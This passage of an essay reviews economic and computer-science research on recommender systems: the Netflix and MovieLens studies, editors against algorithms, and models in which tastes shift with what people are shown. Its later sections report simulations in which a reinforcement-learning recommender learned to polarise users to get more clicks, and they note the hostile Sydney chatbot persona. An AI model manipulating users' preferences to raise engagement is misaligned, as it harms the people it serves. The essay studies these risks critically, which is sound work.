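Here M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time spent listening, and S is the listener's stock of training and experience, which Stigler and Becker called consumption capital. Listening today adds to S, so an hour of listening tomorrow yields more appreciation. Suppose a newcomer needs three hours with a string quartet to get the pleasure that a practised listener gets in one. With practice, the time she needs for that pleasure falls by two-thirds, and she consumes more of it, as people generally buy more of something when its price falls, but her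 underlying desire for music appreciation stays the same.

They explained habit in a similar way. Because searching is costly, it can be sensible to keep buying from a familiar shop. If a search costs C, the good costs p, and the familiar shop's price drifts upwards at a rate δ per purchase, the shopper should search again after roughly √(2C/δp) purchases. Cutting the cost of a search to a quarter halves that number. By this logic, a recommender that greatly lowers the cost of searching could get people to try new things more often without changing their tastes. They also argued that advertising gives people knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about what a product will do for them, and that fashion satisfies a constant wish for social distinction.

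This argument is ingenious, but it supports the economists' view of recommenders less than it seems to. Consumption capital is close to what Bourdieu called cultural capital, and Stigler and Becker joked that "good" music is the music educated people like. They hold taste fixed only at the level of music appreciation in general, and everything more specific can change. If a listener comes to love hip hop because Spotify played it to her for a year, they would count her tastes as stable, even though her preferences have changed in the ordinary sense because of what she was shown. In *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), Becker built this dependence into the theory by treating past experience and social influence as two stocks of capital that affect what people choose.

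Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and defended it as a fruitful way to do economics. It may well be fruitful, but we can't use it to decide which story about the hip-hop fan is true, because it is compatible with both.

### Attention and information

A recommendation could simply remind people that a film exists, or it could also tell them that they would probably like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these two effects in an experiment on MovieLens. The site is non-commercial and recommends films but does not show them, so it has little reason to push one over another. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 films the site was most likely to recommend and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. For the second group,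 the researchers instead used surveys to ask the user how good she expected some of the films to be, which brought them to mind without endorsing them. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

Over six months, users watched about 1.2 per cent of the films in the untouched group, 1.4 per cent of those in the survey-only group and 3.0 per cent of those in the recommendation group. Being reminded of a film evidently mattered much less than having the site recommend it. Recommendations also made users far more likely to open a film's details page, and users who had been unsure about a film moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), a later version of the paper, adds that the effect of information was strongest among less experienced users.

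This is good evidence that people use recommendations to judge what will suit them. But it covers only what they expected of films they had not yet seen, so it does not show whether they enjoyed the films as much as the site predicted. A survey question is also a weaker form of exposure than a picture across the top of a homepage.

The experiment suggests how people's viewing could narrow without their tastes changing. Someone who watches one Korean thriller learns something about how much she would like others, and people prefer films they feel sure about. She may keep choosing Korean thrillers because she is less sure about Danish comedies, even though she might like them just as much.

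### The Netflix model

The most detailed estimates come from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (November 2025, revised June 2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues tried to separate people's demand for a title from the effect of recommending it. This is difficult because Netflix recommends titles to the people it expects to like them. A fan of dating shows who watches the one at the top of their homepage might have looked for it anyway.

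The researchers used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users. Their model assumes that each day a user picks one title or watches nothing, and it gives every title a score for every user:

score = match with the user's taste + bonus if Netflix recommends the title + chance

To calculate the match, the model first learns a list of numbers for each title from the patterns in who watches what. It doesn't need genre labels to place *Love Is Blind* close to *Married at First Sight* and far from action films. A small neural network then processes the titles a user has watched in order, weights some more heavily than others, and condenses them into a list of the same length that represents her taste at that moment. The model multiplies her list and a title's list number by number and adds up the results to get the match.

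The bonus depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large picture at the top of the homepage, among the first 25 recommendations or among the first 100. Leaving the chance term aside, the model then calculates the probability that a user watches a title as e^score divided by one plus the sum of e^score for all the titles, where the "one" stands for watching nothing. A bonus of 1.1 would therefore roughly triple the chance that a user watches a title they were unlikely to watch (e^1.1 ≈ 3).

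To estimate the bonus, the researchers needed similar users who had seen different recommendations. Netflix's system varies what it shows, partly at random, to learn. The researchers assumed that after they accounted for the information the system had about users and titles, the remaining differences in exposure were effectively random.

They could then simulate how other recommenders would affect engagement, measured as the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Engagement would fall by 16 per cent with titles picked at random, by 12 per cent if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 4 per cent under matrix factorisation, an older technique that Netflix used about ten years earlier and that also describes users and titles by short lists of numbers. The last two would also concentrate viewing on fewer titles.

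These numbers could be too high or too low. The researchers used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may make the current system look better than it is. On the other hand, they expect users would trust a worse recommender less over time, which their simulation leaves out. Even so, they estimate that 84 per cent of engagement would survive random recommendations. People can still search for a title by name, and the simulation left the "continue watching" row unchanged.

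### Selection, exposure and targeting

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people watch the titles Netflix recommends to them so much more than average users watch the same titles without a recommendation. They divided the gap into three parts. To illustrate, suppose a title has the paper's average proportions, and 100 out of every 100,000 average users would watch it on a given day without a recommendation.

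| Viewers per 100,000 users | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 100 | 300 |
| Users Netflix chooses for this title | 1,610 | 3,040 |

The gap between 100 and 3,040 viewers has three parts: selection, exposure and targeting. Selection accounts for about 1,510 of the extra viewers, or 51.3 per cent of the gap, because the chosen users were already keener on the title. Exposure is the effect of recommending the title to average users. It triples their chance of watching but adds only 200 viewers, or 6.8 per cent, because so few of them were interested. Targeting accounts for the remaining 41.9 per cent, because a recommendation adds 1,430 viewers among the chosen users, compared with 200 among average users.

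The paper attributes 93 per cent of the gap to selection and targeting combined, which it treats as Netflix's skill at finding the right people. This is the best single number in favour of the economists' view. But the same table shows that 1,430 of the 3,040 viewers, nearly half, would not have watched this title that day without the recommendation. The remaining 6.8 per cent therefore greatly understates the total influence of recommendations.

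The size of the targeting share also depends on the model's assumption that a title in a given position gets the same bonus for every user. A keen user therefore responds more strongly only because of her existing tastes and the other titles on offer. Raising an already substantial chance of watching adds more viewers than tripling a tiny one. If some people are more suggestible than others, the model would not include that difference.

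Targeting helps moderately popular titles most. Very popular titles appeal to almost everyone anyway, and the researchers suggest that the least popular ones may be too niche to target well. Someone with unusual tastes might therefore get less help from the recommender than someone who likes, say, Scandinavian crime series.

To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week randomised experiment on the live service with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed more of one category, such as series or unscripted programmes, and less of everything else. The researchers then measured where the lost viewing went. If the titles that Netflix showed less often lost 100 views and one favoured series gained 20, that series had a diversion ratio of 0.2. They fitted the model to users outside the eight groups and used it to predict these ratios. The predictions had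 a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ratios and accounted for 73 per cent of the variation. That is a good result for predictions about thousands of titles, but the experiment changed recommendations no more than Netflix's routine tests do, and much less than replacing the whole recommender with a random one would.

### Where the taste in the history came from

The experiment supports the model's account of what people do when their recommendations change, but not the further claim that selection measures tastes people had independently of Netflix. The model infers taste from viewing history, and Netflix has been recommending titles for about two decades.

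A man who has never thought about baking contests sees one at the top of his Netflix homepage in January. He watches it, then two more. By March the model infers from his history that he likes baking contests, and when he watches a fourth, his keenness counts as selection. The calculation no longer includes the January recommendation. He may have had a dormant liking for baking contests that Netflix helped him discover, or he may have acquired the liking from the first series. The model and the five-week experiment would fit his viewing equally well in either case.

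Economists have long tried to distinguish people whose past choices cause their later ones from people who keep choosing the same thing because they always liked it. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences develop than in separating the two. That is reasonable for planning a catalogue, but it means that the 51.3 per cent measures taste as it stood in early 2025, regardless of what produced it.

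In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues at Netflix (2026) raise the related concern that views and clicks mix the quality of a title with the behaviour of the recommender, since people pay more attention to whatever ranks higher. Their main remedy uses data from occasions when the system chose titles partly at random and recorded each title's odds of appearing. A view of a title that had a 1 per cent chance of appearing counts ten times as much as a view of one that had a 10 per cent chance, which makes up for how rarely the system shows the first. This corrects for what the system showed people on the day, but it can't correct for how years of earlier recommendations may have changed their tastes.

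A defender of the economists' view can point out how weak a single recommendation is. Even after exposure triples their chance of watching, 99,700 of the 100,000 average users in the example do not watch the title that day. A system with so little influence over uninterested users seems unlikely to create tastes on a large scale. It could still matter if small effects add up over years, as they do in models where taste depends on exposure.

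### Editors against an algorithm

If recommenders serve existing tastes, they should do better than an editor who shows everyone the same thing, and their advantage should grow as they learn about each person. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, tested this at a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly assigned each visit to one of two versions of its homepage. In one, an editor had ordered all the articles. The other was the same except that an algorithm filled the fourth slot, choosing from about 80 articles that the editor had already put on the page. The algorithm used the reader's past clicks and other readers' current clicks to predict which category the reader was most likely to click on, then picked an article from that category.

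In a simple comparison of the two versions, the fourth slot got 1.1 per cent fewer clicks when the algorithm filled it than when the editor did. When the researchers compared each reader's visits with that same reader's other visits, the algorithm did about 4 per cent better. The second comparison leaves out people who came only once, about whom the algorithm knew nothing. The editor did better for readers with up to about three earlier visits. The algorithm moved ahead at around five, and its advantage was 18.5 per cent at 50 visits, after which more data made little difference.

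This is roughly what the economists' view predicts, and a separate online experiment with 1,413 people makes it more convincing. The researchers labelled a randomly chosen article "Recommended for you", labelled it as the editor's choice, or gave it no label. The labels made no detectable difference to clicks, so readers of the news site were probably responding to the articles themselves and not to being told that the articles were picked for them.

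Other results fit this view less well. For six days in January 2018, a programming error cut off new data about individual readers, so the algorithm relied on their clicks from December. Its advantage over the editor disappeared, and clicks on the fourth slot fell to 11 per cent below the editor's level. If the algorithm had been tracking settled tastes, the older data should have worked nearly as well. It seems to have been tracking passing interests, such as a story a reader was following that week. The editor also did better on days with surprising news, including turns in Germany's coalition talks and Olympic gold medals. People wanted to read about those events whatever they had clicked on before, and a journalist could see that sooner than the algorithm could detect it.

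The algorithm also narrowed what people read. The researchers measured how concentrated each reader's clicks were in a few categories, such as politics or sport, by adding up the squared shares of the categories. On the fourth slot, this measure was 6 per cent higher when the algorithm was choosing, and the difference grew as people made more visits. Readers who had narrow habits before the experiment narrowed further. The design can't establish that tastes changed, because the same person saw the algorithm's choice on one visit and the editor's on the next, so a lasting change in her taste would have affected both. The comparison picks up only what differed between the two kinds of visit, which was probably mostly the articles on offer.

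A Carnegie Mellon University summary, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), also reports that experienced editors did better against the algorithm than inexperienced ones. In the published version of the paper, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculated that the best mixture of editors and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13 per cent. These results all measure success by clicks. That was fairer to the editors here than it would have been at a public broadcaster, because the site depended on advertising and its editors watched traffic closely. Still, an editor who gives the fourth slot to a dull but important budget vote has not necessarily misjudged her readers if few of them click on it.

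### What users gain

More viewing is also an uncertain measure of how much good a recommender does. Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claim about the value of recommendations to users, although they think people who keep their subscriptions are probably better off. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. The randomised check makes it unlikely that they simply found what suited the company, but they measured the outcome the company cares about.

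Stigler and Becker's theory gives a reason for caution about using engagement to measure how well a recommender serves people's tastes. In the theory, people use hours of listening or viewing to produce what they want, which is appreciation or enjoyment. A listener with more musical experience may get more out of fewer hours. In the opposite case, which Stigler and Becker illustrated with heroin, past use makes each dose less effective, so a user may take more and more while getting less euphoria. Both people have stable tastes, but a recommender trained on engagement would score the second pattern higher because it involves more use.

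Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, come closer to measuring the benefit. They used a randomised experiment in which a large online retailer replaced a bestseller list with personalised rankings. Shoppers searched and bought more. The researchers estimated that consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to a buyer minus what she pays, rose substantially, even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit. Prices make such an estimate possible, because a shopper who buys a sofa gives up money she could have spent on something else. A Netflix subscriber pays nothing extra to start another episode, so her choice is much weaker evidence of what it was worth to her.

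## The view that recommenders create the tastes they measure

A number of computer scientists and economists think that recommenders create many of the tastes they measure. On their view, what a system shows a person can lead them to like something they would not have liked before, which is called preference change. The platform then records the new liking as if it had always been there. For example, a Netflix viewer's history of watching baking contests would look the same whether Netflix discovered his liking for them or gave it to him.

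The view contains three claims, and someone could accept one without the others. Platforms may mistake the effects of their own rankings for their users' tastes. Repeated exposure may change the tastes themselves. A system rewarded for long-run engagement may score higher by making people easier to please. The work behind these claims consists mainly of equations and simulated users, so its conclusions depend heavily on what each researcher assumed about people. Experiments on real people are a separate line of research.

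### Data that the recommender helped to produce

Platforms regularly retrain their recommenders on what users have recently watched or bought, and earlier recommendations influenced many of those choices. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback loop. They created communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step and each user choosing exactly one. Each user had a fixed true value for every item and knew, on average, 98 per cent of it. The recommender affected only the order in which the items were listed. A user multiplied the value she expected from an item by n^−0.8, where n was the item's rank in the list, and chose the item with the highest result. She therefore chose the second item over the first only if she expected at least 1.7 times as much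 value from it, and the tenth over the first only if she expected more than six times as much.

Chaney and colleagues tested four common ways of ranking items: by popularity, by matching their attributes to the user, by matrix factorisation, and by what the user's social contacts had chosen. They compared these with a random order and an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true values. In one version they trained each recommender once, halfway through. In the other they retrained it at every step after the tenth, on all the choices so far, including those its own rankings had influenced.

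To see whether users were becoming more alike, they paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar to her. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two users have each chosen 50 items, with 10 in common, the result is 10/90, or about 0.11. After a single round of training, the pairs became slightly more alike than they were under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With constant retraining, all four methods made the pairs more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the effect kept growing without giving users more value. The users who came to resemble their partners most also tended to get the least value.

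Suppose a user picks a mediocre film because it is at the top of her list. The next round of training counts her choice as evidence that people like her enjoy such films, so the film moves up their lists and some of them choose it too. After a few rounds, the system has plenty of data suggesting that people like the film, even though nobody particularly wanted to see it.

Chaney and colleagues fixed users' tastes in advance, so nobody's taste changed in this simulation. If the ideal recommender had taken over at the end, the users would have gone straight back to what they had always valued. The result supports the claim that platforms can misread their users, but not the claim that they create tastes. It also depends on users having to choose something at every step and being unable to leave. Unlike most people choosing a film, these users already knew almost exactly what they would enjoy,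 so recommendations gave them very little new information.

Later simulations have less uniform results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on its customers' purchases. This feedback loop led individual customers, mainly medium and heavy buyers, to buy a wider range of items, but it usually concentrated overall purchases on fewer items. Whether customers became more alike depended on which recommender the shop used.

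Misread data also cause trouble for researchers, many of whom test new recommenders on public records from MovieLens, a film site that recommends films by comparing users with one another. Chaney and colleagues point out that these records probably favour new systems that work the same way. They briefly tried weighting choices differently to correct for what the recommender had shown, much as Guo and colleagues do at Netflix, and found that this could both raise value and reduce sameness.

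A recommender learns little about things it rarely shows, so it can miss a taste or overstate one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, conclude that a short-video platform's recommender had missed a taste in this way. A temporary boost for celebrity videos led it to favour related videos for weeks afterwards.

### Tastes that move towards what people see

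Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, dropped the assumption that tastes are fixed. As in the Netflix model, lists of numbers describe a person's taste, p, and an item, q, and the match between the lists, p·q, measures how much she likes the item. Here the match runs from −1 to 1, and each number stands for an attribute, such as a genre or theme. After she has seen the item, her taste becomes

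p + η(p·q)q

rescaled so that its length is again one. Here η (eta) sets how impressionable she is. If she likes an item, her taste moves towards it, and if she dislikes it, her taste moves away. The stronger her reaction, the further it moves.

Suppose the first number stands for crime drama and the second for comedy. A viewer starts with p = (0.8, 0.6), and η is 0.5. The system shows her a pure crime drama, q = (1, 0). Her liking for it is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her first number, giving (1.2, 0.6). The length of that list is √(1.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.34, and dividing by it gives (0.89, 0.45). A second crime drama would shift her tastes further toward crime drama.

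| | Liking for crime drama | Liking for comedy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After one crime drama | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| After two | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Her liking for comedy has almost halved although she has seen no comedies. This is entirely due to the rescaling, without which her comedy number would have stayed at 0.60. Dean and Morgenstern keep every taste at length one for simplicity, so nobody in their model can gain one liking without losing some of another. Real people can probably come to love crime drama without liking comedy less, at least while they have time for both.

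Under this rule, with η still at 0.5, a viewer whose liking for crime drama is only 0.1 will reach 0.97 after watching nine of them. If she starts at −0.1, nine will take her to −0.97. So a system can get high engagement without knowing what she likes best, by repeatedly showing her something she likes even slightly. A viewer who starts at 0.8 falls short of perfect liking by 0.2 on the first crime drama, 0.11 on the second and 0.05 on the third, and the shortfalls total about 0.4 however long she keeps watching. For the viewer who starts at 0.1, they total about 4.7. Over a thousand recommendations, both cases would look like successful personalisation. If people behaved at all like this, high engagement would be very weak evidence that a recommender had found out what they wanted.

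Dean and Morgenstern also considered the effect on a whole population. If the system always shows each person the available item closest to their taste, people with slightly different tastes end up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It differs from polarisation because the population can still hold many distinct tastes.

They then looked for a way to recommend things people like without changing their tastes. Always showing the item closest to a person's taste fails, because unless the match is exact, her taste keeps moving towards that item. Choosing at random from a suitable mix works much better. Suppose the catalogue also contains an item (0.28, 0.96), mostly comedy, which the viewer in the table likes just as much as crime drama, at 0.80, but which lies on the other side of her taste. If the system tosses a coin between the two each time, the shifts cancel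 on average and her taste stays close to where it began. It settles there only if she becomes less impressionable over time, because otherwise each item keeps moving her taste a little to one side. The method also needs a varied catalogue and a good estimate of her original taste, which is difficult to get because showing her items to learn her taste also changes it.

Dean and Morgenstern took the update rule from research on how opinions polarise. Someone who half agrees with an editorial may plausibly agree more after reading it, and someone who detests it may become more opposed. It is less clear that a person mildly bored by one baking contest will dislike the next one more. Under the rule, people could also watch the same thing forever and like it more each time, although Dean and Morgenstern note that users tire quickly of recommendations that are too similar.

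### Familiarity and boredom

*Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (Knight, 2026) presents a model that allows for boredom: enjoyment of a style first rises with familiarity and then falls. The rise comes from what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, the listener's stock of experience. Economic theory usually assumes that more of it is always better. Knight adds the decline, drawing on psychological research from the 1960s and 1970s. Knight, who teaches at the University of Toronto's business school, also describes the model in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. He told Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, that Spotify had kept recommending songs he loved until he couldn't stand them.

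Knight's main example is hip-hop. On 11 August 1973 Clive Campbell, soon to be known as DJ Kool Herc, played a party in the Bronx, using two turntables to loop the percussion breaks from funk records. Even after "Rapper's Delight" became a hit in 1979, black radio stations were reluctant to play hip-hop for years, and the genre took two decades to become the best-selling music in America. Knight asks what would have happened if a recommender had controlled all music discovery in 1978. It would have tried some early hip-hop on listeners used to disco and funk, found that few of them responded, and stopped recommending it. The listeners would have needed several more hearings to enjoy it. The system's prediction about them would have been accurate, but they would have missed a genre they could have come to love.

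An invented example shows how a test can go wrong in this way. A listener plays songs in a familiar style 60 per cent of the time when a service offers them. She plays songs in a new style only 30 per cent of the time at first, but each exposure raises that rate by five percentage points, up to a limit of 80 per cent. The service tests the new style three times, gets rates of 30, 35 and 40 per cent, and drops the style because the average is only 35. Over thirty exposures the average would have been about 71 per cent. The new style would have beaten the familiar one only in a test of fourteen or more exposures. An engineer who looked at the trend in the first three rates instead of their average might have guessed that the new style would overtake the familiar one, though real data are noisy and it would take a great many listeners to detect the trend.

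Knight's curators, who may be people or software, go wrong in one of two ways. Some understand that taste grows but plan over too short a period. Platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, while people take years to learn to like a genre. Others treat taste as fixed, so they take engagement as a measure of how good the music is when it may only reflect how familiar it is.

Curators who treat taste as fixed can end up in what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium, where their beliefs are wrong but their actions never reveal the error. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that the listener plays the familiar style 60 per cent of the time only because she has heard too much of it, and that after a few months' rest she would play it 75 per cent of the time. The service predicts 60 per cent, offers the style constantly and observes 60 per cent. It also predicts that she would play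 a song in the new style 35 per cent of the time, but it has stopped offering that style, so it collects no new data that could contradict this. Because every prediction it checks is correct, the service has no reason to change what it offers, which is the only way it could discover its mistake.

According to Dolan, Knight checked his proofs with a thousand simulated runs. In these runs, curators who treated taste as fixed eventually stopped trying anything new. Some alternated between two items, playing the better one until the listener tired of it and the worse one just often enough to confirm that it was worse. They never found out that the listener would have enjoyed the better one again after a break.

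A less accurate recommender can do better here, because its mistakes sometimes lead it to play a style that tested badly. This gives the listener a chance to get used to the style and a break from her favourites. In the invented example, she loses little while getting used to the new style. Her play rate is below 60 per cent for only the first six exposures, and the shortfalls (30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 points) add up to about one extra skipped song. From the eleventh exposure onwards, she gains 20 points every time.

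Too much noise does harm, though, because many unfamiliar styles are unfamiliar for good reason. If nine out of ten new styles stay at 30 per cent however often she hears them, she loses about 38 plays by hearing each of the nine fourteen times. The one that succeeds then has to come up about 190 times to make up for the loss. In Knight's model, listeners' welfare therefore rises with a moderate amount of noise and then falls. He recommends longer tests, a record of how familiar each listener already is with a style, and more deliberate experimentation than looks sensible in the short run, which together would reduce a service's need for noise.

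Knight's model assumes that one curator controls nearly everything a listener hears, and that people need repeated exposure before they enjoy something new. His own example only partly fits the second assumption, because the teenagers at the Bronx party seem to have liked what they heard at once. A personalised recommender, unlike a radio station with one playlist for everybody, could have identified them and tried the same records on people with similar habits, which might have spread hip-hop faster. The danger Knight describes is more serious when almost nobody enjoys the music at first, and when gatekeepers judge by the average response, as many radio programmers did.

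He also suggests that superhero films are an example of the cycle, because 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which none of them grossed more than $700 million worldwide. Audiences may well have tired of them, but a run of weak films would produce the same figure.

### Systems that gain from changing their users

Knight's curators do harm by mistake. A different worry is about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. An ordinary recommender picks whatever the user is most likely to respond to next. One trained by reinforcement learning may show her something she will probably ignore, if that makes her click more later. YouTube and Meta, among others, have worked on such systems and improved their results with them.

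In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) ask whether a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would learn to change people to get more clicks, which they call user tampering. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users like later. The definition does not require intent, and the system needs no explicit model of the user's opinions. It only has to learn that certain sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks.

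Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated readers of political news. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each reader, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of reader. A strongly left-wing reader, for example, had a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They also built in a polarisation effect. Whenever a reader saw an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles went up, to a maximum of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this loosely on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can harden people's own.

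The recommender learned to exploit the effect. With left-wing readers, it used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. After that it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on much more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It could not polarise centrists and mostly left them alone. It behaved the same way with kinds of reader that were not in its training.

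Rough arithmetic shows why this gets more clicks. A recommender that showed the strongly left-wing reader only left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that it shows her seven left-wing articles, then eight right-wing ones, and that those eight raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the maximum of 75 per cent. Fifteen more left-wing articles then bring the total to 2.8 + 0.8 + 11.25, or nearly 15 clicks.

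Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation effect into their experiment, so it can't show that political news works this way. It does show that a standard learning method will use such an effect if there is one, without being programmed to. A much simpler system got about as many clicks by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticking with whichever had done best. They take this to mean that a recommender could do well without tampering. But about a third of those random choices would have come from the opposing side, so the simple system also polarised its readers, though by accident and probably less.

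One proposed remedy is to estimate a user's tastes at the start and reward the system according to how well its recommendations suit those tastes, so that changing them earns no extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such a system will go on withholding political articles. Avoiding this would require knowing how people's tastes would have developed without the system.

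Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before anyone released it. They trained a neural network to predict these changes from records of what users had seen and chosen. They then compared the predictions with what they called safe shifts, which they considered unlikely to be harmful. One safe shift was no change at all. The other was the change that would happen under random recommendations, which they used as a stand-in for having no recommender. Finally, they trained recommenders to score well by three standards at once: the tastes users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

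The table gives the engagement that each recommender earned in their simulation, judged by each of the three standards.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

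The long-run system without a penalty scored highest on the usual measure, but its users' eventual choices had no value to them when judged by their original tastes. The short-run system also shifted users' tastes considerably, even though its objective didn't reward doing so. Engineers therefore can't solve the problem just by shortening the period over which recommenders optimize.

The penalised systems were trained on all three standards, so their better scores in the last two columns are expected. The penalty also reduces engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but 5.28 is about 30 per cent less than 7.49. Compared with the ordinary short-sighted system, engagement is only about 8 per cent lower, a loss a company might accept more readily.

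Those results came from training on the simulated users directly. A company would have to rely on the neural network's predictions instead, and the method worked fairly well when Carroll and colleagues trained it that way. The predictions overrated the unpenalised long-run system, scoring it 1.28 by users' original tastes when the true score was −0.08, but they still ranked the systems correctly.

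Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulation, by making users with certain tastes more predictable and therefore easier to serve. The simulated users also adjust their own tastes partly for convenience, moving towards whatever they expect the system to offer, an idea the team took from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The method needs a correct account of how people choose from a list given their tastes, although it still worked when that account was moderately wrong. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence real recommenders have.

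Carroll and colleagues' idea of a safe shift is also open to question. Someone without a recommender still encounters culture selectively, through what her friends play and her teachers assign, and this shapes her tastes too. Nor is every change a loss. A listener who learns to love string quartets has drifted from her original tastes, so penalizing drift would discourage the system from helping her. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. Deciding which changes should count against a recommender requires an ethical judgment that can't be made by measuring distance.

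*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit instead of a penalty. It would cap how far a system could move a person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, both at each step and in total. The caps would apply however much engagement the system could gain by exceeding them, whereas a big enough gain can always outweigh a penalty. They could allow slow changes, such as learning to like quartets, while ruling out a rapid slide towards short, loud videos. But somebody still has to choose the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right one will vary with culture and with a person's stage of life.

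The simulated people in these experiments respond to whatever they are shown and never consider how it affects them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose, to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions this leaves them better off, even though they see less. Many people do something similar when they skip a video because they know they would watch ten more like it, and the recommender will probably record the skip as dislike.

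## The view that AI could displace people from choosing their own culture

Recommenders mostly rank works that people have made, and they learn from how people respond. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could replace people in both roles, making, passing on and selecting so much of culture that people would lose most of their influence over where it goes. People would hand over one job at a time, usually because the machine was cheaper or more pleasant to deal with, so no AI system would have to seize control.

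### Culture's dependence on people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media. They borrow their framework from the study of cultural evolution, which looks at why people copy some ideas and customs more than others. Some spread because they help whoever adopts them, as recipes, money and ways of settling quarrels do, and others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Both kinds have always needed people to carry them, which limited the harm they could do. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. People also steer culture on purpose, through schools, criticism and decisions about what to publish. These forces kept cultures roughly suited to human life, though they didn't make them good.

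The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but people still made the works and chose which to share. AI is the first technology that could replace human thinking in both roles. If it did, songs and ideas might spread because software can easily process and repeat them, whether or not they benefited people.

The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that users encountered in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in another company's model. This shows a cultural pattern passing through training data, but people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney funny or alarming. Companies have since adjusted their models to suppress it.

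Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but has less influence. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make and share more work than before, while the cultures remain marginal within modern states. People might have more art they enjoy than ever, most of it made by AI, and human artists might increasingly work with AI curators in mind. They accept that this is not obviously bad in itself. In absolute disempowerment, culture changes too fast for anyone to follow, or AI systems keep spreading ideas that harm people.

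The case for the more extreme outcome also depends on a separate argument in the same paper, that people will lose their economic power as AI replaces their labour. As long as subscribers have money, a streaming service full of AI songs still has to please them.

### Producer, curator and conversation partner

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes three mechanisms. As producers, AI systems undercut human artists on cost and tailor works to each customer. As curators, they take over decisions about which works reach whom. As conversation partners, they replace the friends, teachers and critics with whom people work out what they value. Sahoo considers the last the most profound change. A teenager who talks about every film with a chatbot may never have to defend her opinion to someone who hated it.

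Sahoo also argues that cultural loss is hard to notice. People can tell when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but if their culture has changed what they want, they have nothing to complain about. This is plausible, but it is equally true of changes that most people now welcome, so contentment isn't evidence for or against a loss.

Sahoo proposes measuring human influence from outside, with an index that combines how many widely consumed works people made, how many curating decisions people made, how much people talk to one another instead of to AI, and how diverse the output of AI systems is. The curating part would be hard to calculate, because when a Spotify editor picks a song and software moves it up the playlist a week later, it is unclear who made the decision. The combined score could also hold steady if people stopped making music but talked to each other more,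 so Sahoo would have regulators review a sharp fall in any one part.

### What changes when a chatbot recommends

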